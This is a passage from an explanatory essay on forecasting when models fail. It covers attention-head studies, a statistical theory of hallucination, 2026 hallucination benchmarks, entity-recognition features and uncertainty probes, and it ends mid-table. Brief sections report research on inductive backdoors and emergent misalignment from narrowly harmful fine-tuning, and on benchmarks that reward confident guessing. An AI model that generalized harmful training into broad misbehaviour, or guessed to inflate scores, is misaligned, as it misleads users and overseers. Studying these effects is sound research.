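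However, the result depends on how one sorts the heads. Ablation improved nesting in networks whose heads were sign-matching on the unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablation tended to make nesting worse for both types of head. This may be partly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. Sorting heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings also predicted nesting, and 94% of the flagged networks followed the rule, but a forecaster cannot sort them that way without first running the network on those strings.

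Familiar data can therefore fit more than one account of what a head does, as well as more than one rule the network might follow. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to the male doctors might represent "doctor" or "male". Researchers could find out which by trying a sentence about a female doctor, but not by studying more of the training data.

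The same ablation that strongly changed behaviour on unfamiliar strings reduced accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but are less reliable elsewhere. A component whose ablation changes nothing on ordinary test data could therefore still matter a great deal on other inputs. Causal tests can still help with forecasting. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used features with a demonstrated causal role to predict which answers would be correct.

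### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 language models trained on Qin and colleagues' question task. These models were larger, with six layers and about 19 million weights, and all of them scored perfectly on familiar sentences. They differed essentially only in their random seeds, so nobody could tell from the training settings which rule a model had learned.

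This time the telltale head was one in the first three layers that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those favoured the main-verb rule on unfamiliar sentences. They made up 85% of all the models that favoured the rule, so about 53 of the 79 models favoured it, including about 8 (40%) of the 20 without the head. The head was therefore a useful predictor, but much less decisive than in the bracket networks. On held-out models the AUROC was 0.76.

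Ablating these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and had no effect on familiar ones. As far as this test could show, the heads neither supported the rule nor worked against it. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that a reversal can happen, not as a general pattern.

### From toy tasks to real models

Li and colleagues list several advantages they had over someone studying a commercial model. Their tasks were artificial, they knew the candidate rules beforehand, and they could train hundreds of models to compare. In a large model, a single attention head usually matters less and interpretable patterns are harder to find. Knowing the candidate rules may be the greatest advantage, because it told them which strings to test and what to look for in the attention weights. But their list was incomplete,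 and they discovered the first-symbol rule only from the networks' answers.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, a later study of more realistic models, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted the circuits that 48 image classifiers use for each class. They scored a classifier highly if its circuit for a class stayed similar when the style of picture changed and its circuits for different classes stayed distinct. On a benchmark with four styles, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three standard measures based on activations reached 0.58. The score helps someone choose between classifiers, but it doesn't identify which pictures the chosen one will get wrong.

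The ordinary test score is often a good guide to average accuracy on other data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on new photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. The link was weaker for some artificial distortions and for one set of tissue images. Their result is compatible with the bracket experiment, because the two rules there gave different answers on every unfamiliar string, whereas a new collection of photographs probably contains many pictures on which competing rules give the same answer.

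Large language models also learn broader rules than their trainers intended. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The examples fit the rule "use old names for birds", but they also fit "behave as if it is the 19th century", and the trained model cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Similarly, training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this effect. It also found that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more stable and efficient.

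Once researchers know that such a habit spreads, they can often estimate how far. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rates of unsafe medical and do-it-yourself advice lay close to a single line for all five models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. Lines fitted to four models also predicted the fifth, though less well for unsafe advice than for flattery.

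Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only a model's last three layers produced less unsafe advice on other subjects than training only the first three, even when the models were equally unsafe on medical questions. Someone who knew only how often each model gave unsafe medical advice would have missed this difference.

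## Why language models make up facts

Many facts about people follow no rule, unlike the training data in the bracket experiments, which fitted two. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays is no help in working out another person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

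Kalai and colleagues trace made-up facts to the two stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing.

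### Writing statements and judging them

Suppose every statement in the training text is true. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by copying training documents word for word, but neither would be a good model of the language in general. To show that a model that fits the text will make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

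Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Half the time the judge receives a statement from the training text, and half the time a random member of E, and it has to tell which it has received. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_judge be the share of cases that it misjudges, and err the share of the model's own statements that are errors. Then

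err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often statements that the judge accepts appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's output, so it is a coarse measure of calibration.

The proof counts the errors that the judge accepts separately from those it rejects. Because the two kinds of case are equally common, 2 · err_judge is the share of true training statements that the judge rejects plus the share of E that it accepts. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of its output as they do of E. If the judge rejects, say, 30% of the training text, then rejected statements also make up 30% of the model's output, to within δ. Rejected valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of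 the output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the other rejected statements must be errors. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives the inequality.

The inequality can be tight, as the example of one person's birthday shows. A model with no information about the person gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of its cases. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. By the inequality, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

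Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If accepted statements made up 60% of the training text but only 50% of the model's output, raising the probability of all of them together would make the model fit the text better, and training favors changes that improve the fit. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after post-training. A model that always writes "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the inequality only because its δ is large, since that sentence makes up all of its output but a tiny part of the training text.

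### Facts seen once

To turn the inequality into a forecast, we need to know how hard the judging is. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for arbitrary facts, where each answer is drawn at random and cannot be inferred from the others. Apart from lucky guesses, a model can then get right only the facts it has seen, so the forecast depends on how often it will be asked about facts it has not seen.

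Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new statements will concern facts that the training text doesn't contain. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from obituaries of people whom the text never mentions again. If we remove a statement about Einstein, the other nine still contain his birthday. If we remove one from an obituary, that person's birthday is gone. This is true of two statements in ten, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern a birthday that the text doesn't contain.

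The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, each of the two middle terms comes to about half a percentage point, so at least 19% of the base model's responses are false if δ is negligible. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, and the inequality allows an error rate of zero.

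This result uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. It doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is about sr, close to the lowest possible, and a model could reach that rate while remembering every fact it had seen.

Language models also make false statements for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The training data contain plenty about spelling, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. Base models also repeat errors in their training text, such as popular misconceptions, and make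 more mistakes on questions unlike those in the data.

The theory therefore identifies a kind of failure region. Someone with access to the training text could count how often it mentions each person and predict that a base model will often get exact dates, titles and places wrong for the people mentioned least. The model should get Einstein's birthday right, but it could easily get the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong. Three popular models each gave a different wrong title for it. However, the theory makes the same prediction for two equally obscure people, even if the model has memorised one of their birthdays. It can't identify which answer will be false, or what the false answer will be.

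Other researchers have concluded from arguments of this type that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for base models. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only what it can with a calculator and a table of questions and answers, and otherwise writing "I don't know". Their inequality permits this, because such a program has a large δ. The reply is correct, but the program can decline at the right moments only because a lookup either finds an entry or doesn't. A language model has no such table, so it would need some internal sign of which facts it has in order to do the same.

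### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right scores c points on average, while declining scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

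Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the rest, while the second guesses and gets 4 more right. The second scores 64 to the first's 60, so developers who pick the higher-scoring model will keep it, even though it made 36 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer with invented details.

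They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of 67%.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so it should decline. The table gives the expected score for other combinations.

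| Chance that the answer is right | No threshold, no penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the 75% threshold, the guesser in the example falls to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 points, while the cautious model still scores 60.

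Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold written into the instructions, because a model that isn't told the penalty for wrong answers has to guess how cautious to be. They also want it in the mainstream benchmarks, because one more specialised hallucination test would make little difference while all the others still rewarded guessing. Giving models a search engine reduces false answers, but the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

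All this is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each grading scheme and compare the results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Some tests now subtract points for wrong answers. The main score on the factual tests in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of the AI company Anthropic's reports on its own models, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a similar score that runs from −100 to 100. On both, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure.

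The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The lowest current hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so they give false answers to at most 4% of all the questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It doesn't get the other 21% right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%.

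A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is in third place with 8%. In an earlier snapshot from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy. The table shows both for three models that led on accuracy at different points in 2026, and its last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

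| Model | Questions | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original set | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original set | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis tested in the spring, answered almost every question, even when it lacked the fact. Later models answer more questions correctly and decline a larger share of those they can't. Scores have risen considerably since late 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark and the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. Version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so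 the comparison with 2025 probably understates the progress. The questions are deliberately difficult, and everyday use would produce fewer false answers.

Knowing more facts and declining to answer when unsure are separate abilities. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on two Anthropic models released earlier in 2026, notes that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic's tests of another model also found a surprising number of cases in which the model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

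### Known and unknown names

A model that declines some questions and answers others must have something inside it that separates the two. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

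They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name, and looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", an invented city called Anthon and "20 Angry Men". The feature for unknown names was also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

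To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added them to its activations:

h_new = h + α d

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They did this in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model for 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time. Removing the same direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. When they asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the model normally declined, but with the "known" direction added it made up an answer. Overall, though, adding that direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

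Ferrando and colleagues also found how the features affect recall. Some attention heads in the later layers move facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less even to a famous name, so less information about it reached the answer.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, but those features also controlled refusals in the chat model. So pretraining seems to produce an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, which post-training then connects to the decision to decline. The reply to the inevitability argument requires this kind of signal, though this one indicates whether the model recognizes the name, not whether it knows the fact.

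### A familiar name and a missing fact

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks this model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. When the researchers ran it without the chat format, so that it continued text as a base model does, it gave his sport as "Pickleball".

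In the chat format, "can't answer" features are active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

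A mechanism like this can misfire. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for every question.
2. The model has often met Karpathy's name, so some of the "known answer" features become active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan.
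3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model starts to answer.
4. It has no paper by Karpathy that it can recall, but it does associate Karpathy with deep learning.
5. The most plausible continuation is therefore a very famous paper on deep learning.

By step 3 the model is already committed to answering, and nothing later in the sequence checks whether it has the fact. Suppressing the "known answer" features made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson.

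This is one example, and the evidence for the mechanism has gaps. The researchers got clear effects only from interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Still, the example suggests that models like this are likely to fail on questions about rarely mentioned details of people who are mentioned often, which is a more specific prediction than the count of mentions gives. They should usually decline questions about people they don't know at all.

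A model can recognize an entity and still have stored a wrong fact about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering its recognition features has the usual effect on this wrong belief. Models can also give a false answer to a question they can answer correctly, so a missing fact doesn't explain every false answer.

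### A model that answers by default

If refusal is the default in Claude and Gemma and recognition suppresses it, then they invent facts when the refusal mechanism fails. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a model that seems to work the other way round. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some were about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as the winner of the 1968 Oscar for best actor, and the rest were about events after the training data ended.

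| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts (143) | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure facts (153) | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Later events (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model never declined to answer obscure questions, although it got two thirds of them wrong. It declined only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those mentioned a year. So it appears to respond to the date rather than to gaps in its knowledge.

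Kazei then searched 32,768 autoencoder features for ones that separate refusals from wrong answers. One feature was active in all 147 refusals, and it raises the probability of the word "As", which the model typically uses to start a sentence about its knowledge cutoff. When Kazei added this feature's direction to the activations on 30 questions the model had got wrong, the most probable first word changed to a refusal opening every time, but only about a third of the replies went on to decline. The others started like refusals and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without changing its activations, had the same effect.

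Pushing the activations away from refusal turned most of the refusals into false answers and left at least 93% of the correct answers correct. So removing a refusal did not uncover hidden knowledge, and the refusal direction controls how the reply begins without affecting which facts the model has.

Kazei found nothing comparable for the wrong answers. The features most typical of them represented topics and ways of phrasing a question. Kazei's explanation is that the model produces an invented answer the same way it produces a correct one, but without the fact. This agrees with the Karpathy example, where the last steps would have been the same if the paper had been the right one. It also agrees with the statistical account, in which a good model of the text produces a false birthday when it lacks the date.

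Kazei's search could have missed a feature specific to invented answers, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations and was used at a single layer. Kazei also compared wrong answers mainly with refusals, so a feature active in both would not stand out. Ferrando and colleagues left refusals out and compared wrong answers with right ones in a small Gemma chat model. They found that a feature linked to text about unknown or undisclosed information separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, measured before the answer began. In at least some models, then, activations may weakly reflect uncertainty when the model invents an answer, without any feature being specific to invented answers.

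Kazei suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default. Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not get right. Its developers had included a training stage that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published report on Qwen3 describes no such stage. Kazei inferred these defaults mainly from behaviour and did not trace a circuit from the name to the answer in either model. The models were also far smaller than the ones people normally use. But if the suggestion is right, a forecaster can't assume that an unfamiliar model has the Karpathy mechanism found in Claude. In a model like Qwen3-1.7B, completely unknown names would be as risky as half-familiar ones, because the model does not decline by default.

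## How much warning confidence scores and internal probes give

Qwen3-1.7B never declined to answer questions about obscure facts, but even a model like this assigns a probability to each token it writes. Correct answers tend to have higher probabilities, so anyone who can see the probabilities can use them to choose which answers to check. This method misses some errors, because models also give some wrong answers with high confidence, sometimes even when they have learned the fact.

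### Confident errors on known facts

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model reliably answers a question correctly when asked plainly, but confidently gives a wrong answer when the same question follows a different introduction. One of their introductions imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another told a story about two students and contained deliberate typos. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in *HACK* with 56 more natural introductions.

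To decide whether a model knows an answer, one study asked it the same question six times. For one answer, the model chose the most probable token at every step. For the other five, it chose tokens with some randomness. The model counted as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if none was. The study tested small models from Meta, Google and Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each model got all six answers right on about 66% of the questions and none right on about 30%, so few questions fell in between.

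With the more natural introductions, the models got 4% to 11% of the known questions wrong, and with the story about two students up to 14%. Introductions that weren't misleading could also cause errors. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's first token. The second is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, so 60% for one token and 30% for the next gives a gap of 30 points. The third, semantic entropy, requires several sampled answers, which they sort into C groups with the same meaning. If p_i is the probability of group i, then

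semantic entropy ≈ −(1/C) Σ_i ln p_i

Semantic entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing and 0.69 if there are two meanings at 50% each. A low value means high certainty.

To separate certain answers from uncertain ones, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

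"High certainty" is therefore relative. For Mistral's base model, the threshold in the first study was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, so instruction training made the model's mistakes look more trustworthy. High-certainty errors are also a small share of all answers. On TriviaQA, Mistral's base model got about 5% of known questions wrong under the natural introductions, and about 18% of those errors were high-certainty by the probability measure, which is less than 1% of known questions.

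Any imperfect score leaves some errors above any useful threshold, so finding confident errors may prove little by itself. Simhi and colleagues tested whether the same questions caused confident errors under different introductions. For the base Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random samples of its errors of the same size. The confident errors are therefore partly a stable property of the model and the question, but they don't carry over well to other models. When two models both knew the answers, these errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

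Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low caught errors well in general, but were much worse at catching confident errors. Probes trained on the activations at the end of the answer caught confident errors nearly as well as other errors.

### Known facts, wrong conclusion

Larger models make errors of this type when a question requires them to combine facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For instance, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. They also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. The table shows the results for two models, each with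 a low and a high setting for how long it reasons.

| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong overall | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it missed at least one | Share of errors made with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |

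Errors were two to eleven times as likely when the model lacked a fact. But the models knew both facts for most questions, so in three of the four rows most errors occurred on questions where the model knew both. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, GPT-5.2 made no errors, and Claude made five at the low setting and none at the high one. The models could therefore compare the profiles, but they sometimes failed to recall the deciding fact and use it at the right moment.

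Hu and colleagues explain this as a contest between associations. Suppose that one association leads to the wrong answer and another to the right one, that they occur in the training text with frequencies π_wrong and π_right, and that each leads to its own answer with probability q_wrong or q_right. Then, roughly,

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≈ (π_wrong / π_right) · (q_wrong / q_right)

The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding clue, which is the failure the formula is meant to explain. The frequencies for commercial models are also secret. Hu and colleagues could test only a crude substitute, the scientists' fame on Wikipedia, and found the opposite of the predicted pattern. GPT-5.2 at its high setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous,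 and 13.5% of the time otherwise. They suggest that the harmful associations link a person to a particular award, post or field.

The failure also occurs outside biography. GPT-5.2 got 44 of 500 everyday questions wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 81 wrong. In one of the 500 questions, an inspector is waiting at a test pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it.

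Hu and colleagues tested warning signals on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than GPT-5.2 and Claude, using questions about scientists for which the model had learned both facts. They did not measure how confident GPT-5.2 and Claude were. Three methods based on uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, and three based on activations had 0.57 to 0.73. Checking the answer against both scientists' profiles reached 0.93, but having those profiles makes the model's answer largely unnecessary.

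### Errors that repeat

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to have it solve a problem several times and see how often the answers agree. This fails if the model makes the same mistake each time. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such cases by tracking uncertainty through a model's written reasoning. If a model commits to a wrong approach early, uncertainty in the first few hundred tokens should best predict failure, and including later tokens should only weaken the prediction. If it remains unsure throughout, uncertainty across the whole text should predict failure better than uncertainty in any opening part.

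The researchers computed measures such as entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities, over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each solution and over the full text. They trained a classifier on these measures to predict a wrong final answer. They scored it by average precision, the share of flagged solutions that fail, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. They classed 14 of the 23 combinations of model and test as committed failure and the other nine as persistent uncertainty.

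In the committed group, the best opening part beat the full text by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thoria and colleagues point out that the opening did better in all 14 committed cases, but a case had to meet this condition, among others, to be classed as committed, so the result adds no evidence. They also picked the best of up to six opening lengths, which favours the opening over the full text.

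Repeated answers were more useful than expected from the argument about committed errors. Thoria and colleagues had three models, including one from the committed group, answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 15 times. Agreement among the answers scored about 0.78, against 0.42 for the uncertainty within a single solution. Combining the two signals added 0.03 to 0.05, too little to be sure of with so few questions.

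### Training a probe before the answer

A probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, unlike confidence in an answer, so a system could look up a source or pass the question to a stronger model before answering. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) studied how best to train such a probe.

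Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten answers to each question and train a probe on the share that are wrong, which they call a soft target. Earlier probes learned from one answer per question, labelled right or wrong. If a model's most probable answer is correct but has a probability of only 40%, the usual label would be "right", although the model will be wrong 60% of the time if it samples its answers. The soft target here would be about 0.6. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the risk, and if the true risk is 50%, the share will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

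Their probe also learns which parts of the question to look at. If h_j is the activation at token j in one layer, the probe calculates

a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

risk = σ(w · Σ_j a_j h_j + b)

The vector q determines how much weight a_j each token gets, w is the direction that separates risky questions from safe ones, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts q, w and b to minimise

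−y ln(risk) − (1 − y) ln(1 − risk)

averaged over the questions, where y is the soft target. For any one question, this is smallest when the predicted risk equals y. The language model itself does not change.

The table gives the average AUROC over the five small models they tested, calculated from their results. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

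| Warning signal | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Simple probe, all tokens weighted equally | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Probe that weights tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same probe with soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| The same probe, trained on activations from after the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

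Most of the improvement came from weighting the tokens, and soft targets added two or three points. The best layer was often in the middle of the network, so a system could get its warning before the model finishes processing the question. Waiting for the answer added almost nothing on Natural Questions but helped a good deal on HotpotQA, probably because the model makes some of its mistakes while combining the facts.

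Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and each set of questions, so their figures show how well a probe works on questions like those it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had found that a probe trained on trivia was of little use on math problems.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

An AUROC averaged over all errors can hide a group of errors that the probe misses almost entirely. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of false answer. Asked to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that knows nothing about any Brenda Johnston may write "Portland", a plausible city with no connection to the name. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may write "Chicago" because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The right answer is Honolulu. (The paper's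 example of the same association leading to a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself a mistake of this kind. Obama taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

Cheang and colleagues sorted real errors into these two groups by stopping the later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a detached invention otherwise. Llama 3 8B produced 1,406 association-driven errors, 7,381 detached inventions and 3,506 correct answers.

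Earlier research had found that a model recalls a fact in three steps:

1. In the early layers, it builds up information about the subject at the position of the name.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. The upper layers pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for.

Cheang and colleagues found that association-driven errors go through the same retrieval steps as correct answers. When they disrupted the activations at the name or at the last token, correct answers and association-driven errors changed in similar ways, while detached inventions changed much less. In the middle layers, the activations at an unfamiliar name were about 5% weaker. Because so little information came from the name, the last-token activations stayed similar across detached inventions, so a probe can learn to spot them. For correct answers and association-driven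 errors, the activations shift in a different direction for each subject.

The AUROC of common warning signals for Llama 3 8B shows the consequences.

| Warning signal | Detached inventions | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
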